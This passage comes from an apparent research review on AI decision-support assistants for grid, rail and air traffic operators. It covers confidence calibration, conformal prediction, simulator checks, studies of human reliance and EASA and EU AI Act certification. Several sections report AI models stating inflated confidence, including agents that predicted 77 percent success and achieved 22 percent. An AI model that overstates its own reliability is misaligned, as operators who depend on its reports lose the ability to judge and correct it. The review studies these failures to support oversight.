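| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | Questions with clear evidence | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | Questions with buried evidence | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | September 2026 | Questions with clear evidence | 98.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | February 2026 | Long programming tasks | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | Long programming tasks | 61% | 27% |

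The programming figures are from Kaddour and colleagues, who asked each model to review finished work. The other rows come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), with the averages for Claude Fable 5 calculated from the paper's results by confidence band. When the evidence was harder to find, Claude Fable 5's confidence fell less than its accuracy, and the gap between them grew from about 2 points to 8. Each condition had only about 120 questions, so part of this increase could be chance. GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90 percent confidence for all 123 of its answers to the clear questions, so a confidence threshold below 90 percent would have screened out none of them.

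No model in that study declined to answer, though the test gave no credit for declining. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested abstention directly in a pilot study of 1,000 legal questions, where GPT-6 Luna had to choose the right court ruling from a list. When the list contained no right ruling, the model still chose a ruling 60 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 91 percent. An operator could face the same problem if an assistant always picks the best of its candidate actions, even when none would work. Discarding answers below 90 percent confidence removed many wrong choices, but finding a suitable threshold requires cases with known answers.

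*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to abstain by rewarding it for answering factual questions only when it can answer them correctly. The model made fewer confident errors, and its accuracy on questions it could answer stayed about the same. The report warns that a model that abstains too often is safe but unhelpful. The test questions were of the same kind as those used in training, so the results don't show whether the model would abstain on a new kind of problem.

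On long tasks, a model's confidence tends to be a poor guide to whether it will succeed until late in the task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models, among them Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. At the last step, confidence separated success from failure well, with an average AUC of 0.85, but halfway through, no signal they tested exceeded 0.60. The models often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence referred to a plan they later dropped. Barkan and colleagues found that several models became more overconfident during a task.

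A reliable confidence figure at the end of a 15-minute study comes too late for a grid operator who has five minutes to decide. It would be more useful in planning for the next day, when the operator can discard a doubtful study and have the assistant start again. Li and colleagues found that restarting after a run ended with low confidence worked better than intervening during the run.

### Recalibrating on recent cases

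The simplest remedy is to adjust the confidence figures to match recent results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that this reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 points to 1. But the adjustment doesn't change how the model ranks tasks by confidence, and that ranking was little better than chance at separating successes from failures, with an AUC of 0.58. An operator would learn that the assistant succeeds on about a third of tasks, but very little about which tasks those are.

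Recalibration also needs recent cases with known outcomes. A calm month provides hundreds, but they don't show how to correct the system's confidence levels for the first storm of the season.

### Conformal methods that adapt

Conformal prediction, which offers a set of options that contains the right one with a stated probability, has a related weakness. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that if hard cases become more common, the set will contain the right option less often than stated. In the earlier example, the 90 percent guarantee held overall because the set contained the right option in 95 percent of easy cases and 62 percent of hard ones. If the share of hard cases rises from 15 to 40 percent, the overall figure falls to 82 percent.

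Adaptive conformal inference corrects for this by learning from its misses. It adjusts the permitted miss rate *α<sub>t</sub>* after each case:

*α<sub>t+1</sub>* = *α<sub>t</sub>* + *γ*(*α* − *e<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *α* is the target miss rate, *e<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and *γ* controls how quickly the permitted miss rate adjusts. With a target of 10 percent and *γ* = 0.05, each miss lowers the permitted rate by 4.5 points, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.5 points. Starting from 10 percent, three misses in a row push the rate below zero, so the assistant has to list every possible action.

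The method works well for forecasts. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that the standard method's coverage fell below the stated level after an abrupt change, while adaptive inference and several methods that favour recent data restored it. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites a study of European electricity markets in which another method that uses feedback raised coverage from about 74 percent to the intended 80.

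These are long-run averages. With the settings above, the standard guarantee is that the average miss rate over *T* cases is within 19/*T* of the target. That margin is 1.9 percentage points over 1,000 cases, but at ten recommendations a day, it takes 100 days to reach 1,000. Over the 20 recommendations of a two-day storm, the margin is 95 percentage points, so the guarantee is practically useless. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) explains why no method can fully solve this. The assistant builds its set before the outcome is known, so an unforeseen change at that moment can make a miss almost certain.

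Some changes can be foreseen. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) presents a method that anticipates changes and reports much better coverage than methods that only react to them. A grid company with a storm forecast could widen its prediction sets before the storm arrives. Adaptive methods also need the right answer after each case. The actual price or demand becomes known within hours, but a grid company may never learn whether a different switching action would have been better.

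### Checking the recommendation in a simulator

For power grids, a physical simulation can test an action before the operator sees it. The program applies the proposed switching to a model of the current grid and solves the power-flow equations. For the real power *P<sub>i</sub>* entering the grid at each point *i*, these are

*P<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *V<sub>i</sub>V<sub>j</sub>*(*G<sub>ij</sub>* cos *θ<sub>ij</sub>* + *B<sub>ij</sub>* sin *θ<sub>ij</sub>*)

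where *V* is voltage, *θ<sub>ij</sub>* is the difference in phase angle between two points, and *G<sub>ij</sub>* and *B<sub>ij</sub>* describe the electrical connections. A matching set of equations covers reactive power, which affects voltage. The program then compares every line's current and every voltage with its limits.

This check is strong because the equations come from physics and hold in storms as well as in calm weather. If two identical parallel lines carry 80 megawatts each and the assistant proposes to disconnect one, the simulator will show about 160 megawatts on the other, whether or not the situation appeared in the assistant's training data. A faster neural network that imitates the simulator would lose this advantage, because such networks typically become less accurate when the grid's layout changes, according to *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable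 Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (2026).

Several grid assistants built on language models already work with simulators. The model in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) writes switching plans in a fixed format that software can check before anyone carries them out. The GPT-4o assistant in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* reruns the power flow after each proposed repair until no limit is violated or it runs out of attempts. *GridMind* (2025) also checks the simulation itself before the language model interprets the result, for instance by confirming that the calculation reached a solution and that power in and out balance closely.

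Suppose a simulator exposes 24 of the invented assistant's 30 wrong recommendations in two-line storms and rejects none of the 70 right ones. The operator then sees 76 recommendations, and 92 percent of them are right, even though the assistant's confidence figures haven't improved. The simulator misses the other six errors. It may have the wrong line limits for a hot day, or no record of a crew working at the substation. An ordinary power-flow calculation also describes a steady state, so it can miss oscillations and fast voltage collapse. The assistant may also simulate the wrong thing. *PFAgent* (2026) treats turning a written request into the right simulation as a separate reliability problem, since the software has to choose the correct grid model and change the correct loads.

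Railways and air traffic control also have simulators, but these can verify less. A railway simulator can check whether two trains would need the same track at the same time. It can't calculate from physical laws how long a repair will take or how quickly passengers will board, though either may determine whether the plan works. An air traffic simulator can project two flight paths and measure the distance between them, but it has to assume when the pilots will turn and how much traffic a tired controller can handle. These assumptions are based on past behaviour, so on an unusual day the simulator and the assistant can both be wrong.

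### A test for one assistant

A developer can test how its assistant's confidence behaves in new conditions by withholding a whole type of scenario, such as two-line storms, from the data used for training, calibration and choosing thresholds. The assistant then advises on that type for the first time, and the developer repeats the test with each of the other types. Removing individual cases at random wouldn't work, because similar storms would remain in the training data.

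Before the test, the company should set the confidence threshold and the results the system must achieve. These should include the success rate of recommendations above the threshold, the share of errors that trigger a warning, the number of false alarms a day, and whether each warning comes before the deadline for the decision. The company should also run a simple alternative on the same cases, such as a count of lines out of service combined with a power-flow check. If the confidence figure catches no errors that this alternative misses, it isn't worth an operator's attention.

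About 100 independent cases of each type are enough to expose a serious problem. If recommendations with 90 percent confidence were right 90 percent of the time, 80 or fewer out of 100 would be right in only about one test in 500. The cases have to come from many different storms, as in any simulated test.

A failure on one withheld type would show that the figure can't be trusted everywhere. Success is harder to interpret, because the number of types matters as well as the number of cases. If the figure proved reliable on all six withheld types, the company could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the figure fails on fewer than 39 percent of such types. Even that assumes the next unfamiliar situation will be no stranger than the six the company withheld.

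## Do indicators lead operators to rely on the system correctly?

Even a reliable confidence figure helps only if it changes what an operator does. Supporters of capability indicators expect operators to work out their own answer when the figure is low, and to save time by accepting the advice when it is not. Doubters think operators will ignore the figure, overrule good advice, or heed a warning and then do no better than the assistant would have. Experiments have had mixed results, and much of the variation comes from how well people do the task on their own.

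### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust the grid assistant but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but accept its advice anyway at the end of a night shift.

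Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

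Operators can rely on a machine appropriately only if their trust varies with its abilities. Lee and See call the match between trust and ability "calibration", and use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. The invented grid assistant is right in 98 percent of normal situations and 60 percent of those with missing measurements. If an operator trusts it almost equally in both, that trust has poor resolution, even if it suits the assistant's average of 92.3 percent.

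More trust is therefore the wrong goal, even though it can improve results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, discuss an earlier experiment in which people tried to detect deception. They were right 51 percent of the time alone, and the AI was right 87 percent of the time. Showing them the AI's accuracy or its explanations made them accept more of its advice, both right and wrong. Their results improved because the AI was much more accurate than they were, not because they had learned when to doubt it.

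### What a warning can add

Operators could make more correct decisions if they knew when to doubt the invented assistant. Suppose they decide correctly 90 percent of the time on their own, and the assistant flags the 200 of its 1,000 recommendations with the lowest confidence. Of the 800 unflagged recommendations, 784 are right. If the operators follow those 800 and decide the 200 flagged cases themselves, they get another 180 right, for a total of 964. They would get 923 right by accepting every recommendation and 900 by ignoring the assistant.

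The number of flags also matters. The table uses the confidence groups from the earlier test and assumes operators are right 90 percent of the time in every group.

| Cases flagged | Flags on wrong advice | Total correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 923 |
| 80 least confident | 37 | 952 |
| 200 least confident | 61 | 964 |
| 500 least confident | 72 | 945 |
| All 1,000 | 77 | 900 |

Flagging 500 cases instead of 200 makes the result worse, because the assistant gets 289 of the 300 additional cases right and the operators would get only 270.

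The whole gain depends on operators acting on the flags. If they accept flagged recommendations like any others, the total goes back to 923. If they act on a random half of the flags, they keep half the gain, about 20 correct decisions.

The 90 percent is also doubtful, because situations that are hard for the assistant are probably hard for people too. Operators who are right in 900 of 1,000 situations might get 96 percent of the unflagged cases right but only 65 percent of the flagged ones. With 200 flags, they would then be right in 914 situations, which is fewer than if they accepted all of the assistant's answers, because the assistant gets 69.5 percent of the flagged cases right.

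With 80 flags, the same 65 percent would give 932. That is still a small gain, because the assistant is right in only 54 percent of those cases. A company that doesn't know how well its operators handle hard cases would do better to start with few flags.

### Pilots with an icing aid

An early experiment gives good reason to expect that a live confidence display can help operators rely on a system correctly. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

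The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The comparison group learned a single overall reliability figure beforehand, which is roughly what a manual provides. The experiment therefore suggests that a live display works better than an overall figure, but it doesn't show that a live display would work better than a manual with a success rate for each scenario.

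The pilots could also see how the aircraft responded and try something else, but a grid operator may not get a second attempt if the wrong switching action trips a line within minutes.

### When people do no better than the machine

Zhang and colleagues found that a confidence score can change people's reliance without improving their decisions. They asked 72 non-expert crowdworkers to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker practised on 20 people and then judged 40 more, spread evenly over five levels of AI confidence. The workers made their own prediction first and then chose between it and the AI's. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

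Workers who saw the AI's confidence chose its answer more often when that confidence was above 80 percent, while workers who didn't see it chose the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Seeing the score therefore helped workers match their trust to the AI's ability, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer.

Joint accuracy did not improve. The workers alone were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the AI, and were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. They already mostly agreed with the AI when its confidence was high, and their own answers were no better than the AI's when its confidence was low. The same is true of the invented operators who get 65 percent of the flagged cases right.

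Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by training a version of the AI without marital status, the most useful piece of information, and telling them it was missing. This made no significant difference to joint accuracy, but the advantage was modest because the weaker AI was still almost as accurate as the full one. By contrast, an operator who knows that a repair crew is at the substation has information that could rule out a recommendation altogether.

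People can also rely too little on an AI that is more accurate than they are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right 49.8 percent of the time, well above their accuracy without the AI but far below its past accuracy. With explanations added, their accuracy barely changed, at 48.8 percent, but their confidence rose. The more confident participants were in their initial answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's when it differed.

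*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations so that experiments measuring different things can be compared.

| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
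| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI helped people on average, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was 4 points lower than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was higher than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

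Confidence figures, explanations and the type of participant each made no significant difference across the experiments. This suggests that a confidence figure alone may not help much, but the evidence is not decisive, because the experiments differed greatly in other ways and a well-calibrated figure may help where a poorly calibrated one does not.

The invented assistant outperforms its operators overall, 92.3 percent to 90 percent, so a company relying on the meta-analysis would expect operators using the assistant to do worse than if they always followed it. The flags are useful because they separate the cases where the assistant is better from those where the operators are better. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing work this way, but only three of the experiments assigned parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but too uncertain to distinguish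 from zero.

### Forms of indicator

The same information about the assistant's limits can reach an operator in several forms.

| Form | What the grid operator gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Right in 8 of 10 similar cases" | The operator has to decide how low is too low |
| Traffic light | Green, amber or red | Cases of the same colour can differ a lot |
| Warning only outside the range | A message in some cases and silence in the rest | Silence may mean that the monitor has failed |
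| Warning with a reason | "Readings from substation B are missing" | It takes time to read, and the reason may be incomplete |
| Document read before use | Success rates for each scenario | The operator has to remember it during a storm |

A percentage gives the most detail, if it is calibrated. Zhang and colleagues expressed theirs as a number of times out of ten because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. In their experiment, figures between 60 and 80 percent had little effect on behaviour, so many users may not benefit from the finer gradations.

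A traffic-light display uses confidence thresholds set by the company. On the invented test, green could cover the 800 most confident recommendations, of which 98 percent are right. Amber would cover the next 120, with 80 percent right, and red the last 80, with 54 percent right. Operators wouldn't have to set their own thresholds, but if the company set them wrong, it would mislead every operator at once.

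Warnings that appear only outside the range demand the least attention. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a similar approach for plans made hours ahead. The software keeps recalculating an accepted plan with new forecasts and alerts the operator when conditions exceed the plan's limits. A small sign that the monitor is running would help operators tell whether the absence of an alert means that conditions are within those limits or that the monitor has failed.

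Telling operators why a warning appeared is different from explaining a recommendation. The experiments above tested explanations of recommendations, such as how much each personal detail contributed to an income prediction, and found no benefit. However, Zhang and colleagues tested explanations on only nine people, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. A reason for a warning, such as "Readings from substation B are missing", gives the operator something to check that doesn't depend on the assistant's reasoning. That should make it more useful, but explanations of recommendations showed no benefit, which is a good reason to test it first.

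The process-control simulator in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) models a formaldehyde plant. Its suggestion box names the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds and gives a short procedure. Operators have to acknowledge the suggestion before following it, which makes them less likely to overlook it but adds a step when they are busy.

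A document can describe patterns of failure in more depth than a warning, and operators can study it when they aren't busy, but nothing prompts them to recall it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) combines instruction before use with on-screen recommendations about when to use the AI. In its test task, people look for traffic lights in blurred street images. A grid company could likewise teach operators about missing measurements in advance, then show a one-line reminder when measurements go missing.

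An indicator can also take the operator's trust into account. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes software that estimates how much a person trusts a system and how trustworthy the system is at that moment, then shows a warning based on the gap between the two. Its trial had 15 participants, eight with a relevant background and seven without, spread over three scenarios. This sample is large enough to try out the procedure but too small to show whether such warnings improve decisions.

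### Lists that grow with uncertainty

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers that gets longer when the model is less certain, so it gives both advice and a warning. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people benefit from this. The main trial had 450 paid participants from the general public, 50 in each of nine groups. They named objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. They had either no help, a list of the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set.

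The lists of three and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often, so any difference had to come from the varying length. The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers and led to more accurate decisions in all three tasks. Most of the advantage came from cases in which the set contained a single answer. The conformal sets did not consistently save time.

The participants also relied on the sets to a sensible degree. In the photograph task, they knew the sets were right 94 percent of the time, and they chose an answer from the set in 95 percent of cases.

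But in two of the three tasks, the model alone did better than people who had its help. In the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59 percent of the time, while the model's first choice was right 67 percent. In the photograph task, people with the sets did better than the model alone, but they tended to do worse with the sets than without them on objects the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and buckets. Similarly, a grid assistant that is weak in storms could make its operators perform worse in storms than they would without it.

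Choosing from the list is another problem. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory gives no single best way for a person to use a set, whereas a calibrated probability fits directly into a calculation of costs and benefits. In the earlier grid example, the assistant listed every action with at least 15 percent confidence. It would list the same two actions whether its confidence in them was 50 and 30 percent or 82 and 16 percent, though the operator's choice is much easier in the second case. Showing a calibrated probability for each action would solve this.

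### False alarms and time pressure

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that didn't matter. The flags in the invented example could easily cause it. Of the 200 flagged recommendations, 139 are right, so an operator who checks them all will find nothing wrong with about seven in ten. Checking is still worthwhile if operators get 90 percent of the flagged cases right, but it won't feel worthwhile to an operator who has just confirmed the assistant's answer five times in a row.

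A company can therefore get better results from fewer flags, and the grid competition's attention budget also rewarded raising fewer. Eighty flags that operators always act on give 952 correct decisions. To do better with 200 flags, operators would have to act on more than about 71 percent of them. The updated sepsis model, which raised 24 false alerts for every true one when judged hour by hour, shows how far a detector can be from justifying that response rate.

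Fewer warnings also mean more missed errors, and people may react differently to misses than to false alarms. In the third experiment of a railway study, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 people from a university's participant pool evaluated an AI that looks for people near the track. To separate the two kinds of mistake, the experiment included an AI that was perfect, one that missed some people, and one that missed some and also raised false alarms. The participants were not railway staff, who might judge a false alarm more harshly because they know the consequences of an unnecessary stop.

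Time pressure reduces the value of a flag even when the operator believes it. If 60 of the 200 flagged cases leave the operator too little time to work out an answer, and the operator accepts the assistant's recommendation instead, the total drops from 964 to about 952. If the assistant had withheld its recommendations, the operator would have had no answer to use in those 60 cases. When time is short, showing a doubtful recommendation with a warning is therefore better than hiding it.

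Flags also tend to arrive together. An operator can manage two a day, but a storm might bring 40 recommendations in one eight-hour shift. If the assistant flagged half of them and the operator needed 15 minutes to work through each flagged one by hand, that would take up five hours of the shift.

Koster and colleagues observed how the time available affects operators' decisions. In two sessions in the control room of TenneT, the Dutch and German grid operator, they asked operators to think aloud while working. Forecasts become more certain as real time approaches, but operators have less time to decide. Koster and colleagues conclude that no single way of working with the assistant suits every stage. A day ahead, operators can compare plans for several forecasts, but in real time they need a single plan quickly. It would make sense to vary the indicator too, with percentages and reasons for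 next-day planning and a simple colour or warning for the last few minutes.

### Tests with professional operators

AI4REALNET has supported one published test of an assistant with professional operators. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied GridOptions in TenneT's control room. All eight senior operators who used the tool took part, and all were experts. Each worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded lines and the switching actions that would relieve them.

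| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. The usability and workload scores are less impressive than they look because Viebahn and colleagues had chosen two of the three operators for their excellent results in the first part.

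These scores show that operators can use the tool, but not whether they rely on it correctly. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool never gave poor advice during the test, so operators had no chance to reject any. They also say that a more stressful situation might have given different results. We can't judge whether a trust score of 69 is too high or too low without knowing how often the advice is right.

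One observation relevant to reliance is that the operators sometimes skipped the last step, looking at the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. This saves time when the actions are familiar, but an unusual action could go unnoticed until someone starts to carry it out.

Judging by the titles, this is the only test with operators among the project's publications listed on CORDIS. The project summary there includes no results from operators.

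TenneT could easily add wrong advice to the test. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a suitable design. In the first phase the AI is right in every scenario, and in the second it is right in only 60 percent, because it fails under a specific condition unknown to the participants. If eight operators each decided 50 situations, 15 of them with wrong advice, TenneT would have 120 chances to observe over-reliance. Half of the wrong advice could come with a warning. That would be enough to detect a large effect of the warnings but probably not a small one, because the 120 decisions would come from only eight people. The other 280 decisions would show whether the warnings also led operators to reject good advice.

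Air traffic researchers already run simulations that could include such a test. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* describes trials of ASTRA, a tool that forecasts complex traffic up to an hour ahead and suggests changes of altitude, speed or route. The participants were traffic flow managers, controllers and their supervisors, all experts in the work the tool supports.

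Field studies of air traffic controllers suggest that professionals go by more than what a display shows. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) draws on observation of UK controllers and interviews with controllers and trainees, and treats trust as something people build and maintain through everyday practice. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) finds that controllers continually assess their colleagues and institutions as well as their tools. It recommends training on what AI agents do well and badly, and procedures for monitoring them after introduction. Neither study measured how often controllers followed good or bad advice. But if they are right, controllers will take a warning light more seriously when they trust the organisation that tested the system and chose what triggers the light.

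## What should certification rest on?

Controllers can reasonably take a warning light more seriously if a competent organisation has approved the system behind it, but regulators and engineers disagree about what approval should require. Some would freeze the model, state the conditions it is meant to work in and demand proof that it performs well enough there. Others would accept less evidence at the start, monitor the system closely in service and withdraw it if the results were poor. A third group wants a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular control room will be safe with the system in use.

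The basis for certification could change what the hypothetical grid assistant is allowed to do. Suppose the regulator requires 90 percent success in every scenario. If certification rests on proof for a frozen model, the assistant would be allowed to give advice in normal operation and single-line outages, but not in storms that take out two lines, where it is right 70 percent of the time. Under a monitoring approach, the regulator might allow storm advice on probation. It might also allow storm advice under a safety case, if the company could show that a power-flow check and trained operators catch enough of the errors.

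In the earlier example, the check exposes 24 of the 30 wrong answers in every 100 storm cases. If operators spot half of the other six, three wrong actions go ahead. But if the check misses those six because its line limits are wrong, operators who see the same limits on their screens will probably miss them too, and all six will go ahead. The safety case reviewer has to decide whether three or six is more believable.

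### Proof for a fixed model

EASA's framework relies mainly on learning assurance, the planned evidence that a fixed, trained model meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. With conventional aviation software, engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement and test it. They can't do this with a neural network, because it learns its behaviour, such as when to advise a climb, from data instead of having it written in code. EASA therefore also scrutinises the data and the training process.

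The developer first writes requirements for the machine-learning component, including its operational design domain (ODD), then collects data and checks that they are accurate and represent that domain. Training and test data must stay separate. After training, the developer tests the model on unseen data, converts it to run on the operational hardware and tests it again, because conversion can change its answers. For example, if a network scores two actions 4.02 and 3.98, and the hardware rounds to one decimal place, both scores become 4.0 and the actions tie.

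The amount of evidence needed for certification depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. For AI tools used by approved aviation organisations, EASA suggests that a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that standard, a simulator that exposes 24 of 30 errors would not exempt a grid assistant from approval, because it misses six.

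The US Federal Aviation Administration takes a similar approach in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Regulators can assess each version of a learned system much as they assess other designs, but a learning system needs continuing assurance. The roadmap sets out principles, such as starting with low-risk uses, and leaves most detailed methods to later work and industry standards.

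One such standard is ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from the standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States. It describes a development process for aviation products that contain machine learning, both in aircraft and on the ground. At first it covers only models trained before use through supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers), so it wouldn't help much with a grid-style agent that learns by trial and error. If both regulators accepted it, a developer could prepare one set of evidence for both.

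### When the proof no longer applies

EASA's 2024 concept paper calls for two kinds of monitoring to let people know when they have left the declared operational design domain. One checks whether the inputs stay within that domain, and the other checks whether confidence in the output is at the expected level. Two further objectives cover what the user should get from these monitors.

Objective EXP-18 requires training and instructions that include procedures for handling the monitors' outputs. A grid company's procedure might be to treat any recommendation as unverified once a second line is out, run a power-flow calculation, and call a colleague if less than ten minutes remain. Without a procedure, one operator might ignore an amber light while another might reject every recommendation that came with one.

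Objective EXP-19 requires the user to learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. In the opening example of an overloaded line, the operator had five minutes to choose a remedy. A monitor that runs every five minutes could warn the operator just as that time ran out, so the developer would have to run it more often or trigger it whenever a line trips.

Neither objective sets a maximum number of false alarms or a minimum share of failures that a monitor must detect. Two applicants could both claim to meet EXP-19, one with a monitor that gives one alarm a month and the other with a monitor that gives 37 a day. The regulator would have to decide case by case what is acceptable, or a later standard would have to set the limits.

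Under EASA's objective HF-15, an assistant that uses natural spoken language must be able to provide information about its capabilities and limitations. EASA's reason is that human-like conversation can make people expect too much of it. If a controller asks whether the assistant can plan around a storm, the assistant should describe what it can and can't do.

The objective doesn't specify where that reply should come from. A language model that composes it freely may exaggerate, like the agents that predicted a 77 percent success rate and achieved 22 percent. It would be safer for the developer to store the tested success rates and limits for each scenario and have the assistant read out the relevant entry. EASA also wants users to be able to turn off speech and continue by other means. It considers a mute button insufficient because the information still has to reach the user.

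These objectives fit more easily into the existing rules for cockpits than into those for air traffic control. A certification rule for large aeroplanes already covers the design of flight decks to prevent and manage human error, and EASA considers it a valid starting point for AI that assists pilots. No equivalent rule covers all of air traffic management. A provider must assess the safety of a change, including its effect on people, but need not do so from a human-factors perspective. For now, EASA refers developers to existing methods from SESAR and Eurocontrol.

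### From guidance to binding rules

The objectives are not yet general legal requirements. The concept paper describes itself as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, though EASA can refer to it in individual approval projects. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for turning the guidance into rules, divides the work into a general framework and later adaptations for each part of aviation. The table shows the stage each document has reached.

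| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2, without reinforcement learning | Published, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them | Comments closed in March 2026, replies still pending in September |
| Second rule proposal | Application to individual parts of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |
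| Concept paper, proposed Issue 3 (June 2026) | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Comments closed on 12 August, still a proposal in early December |

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the decision on the general requirements for 2027. EASA planned to consult on the second proposal in the first quarter of 2026 and expected a European Commission act to follow in 2027. But the second proposal was still to come when Ryan (2026) reported on the programme in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, so the 2027 date for the Commission act looks optimistic.

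Reinforcement learning is further from being covered by binding rules than the June document might suggest, because the rulemaking builds on Issue 2, while Issue 3 changes only the guidance. Reinforcement learning also fits learning assurance poorly. An agent generates much of its own training data by acting in a simulator, so checking the data means checking the simulator as well. The agent's behaviour also affects which situations it meets, so one that learns to relieve overloads early will rarely practise on severe ones, even if the simulator can produce them.

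In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposed first rules limit how critical an AI system's function may be and bar safety-related systems from learning during operation. Developers would train these systems offline and release updates through a controlled, documented process. Andrew Mitchell, a pilot-training manager quoted in the same article, says EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or 3A before 2035. Certification over the next few years would therefore mainly concern assistants that advise.

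The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and that systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, the second condition would exclude many neural networks, however well they performed in tests. The association also warns that an AI system may produce a made-up answer at the limits of its ODD without alerting the user. EXP-19 could prevent some of that harm, but only if the monitor detects the limit.

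### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a capability indicator by law. For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and robustness, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including resilience to faults and protection against attacks such as manipulated inputs.

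A developer could arguably satisfy Article 13 with a manual that gives the invented assistant's average of 92.3 percent and adds that storms and missing measurements may reduce it. An operator would learn much more from the separate figures of 70 and 60 percent. The Act leaves the choice of measures largely to developers and technical standards.

How these requirements reach an assistant depends on the industry.

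| Industry | Route | Who assesses the system |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids | The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity | The developer |
| Railways | Article 106, through EU law on railway interoperability | Railway authorities and assessment bodies |
| Aviation | Article 108, through EU aviation law | EASA and national authorities |

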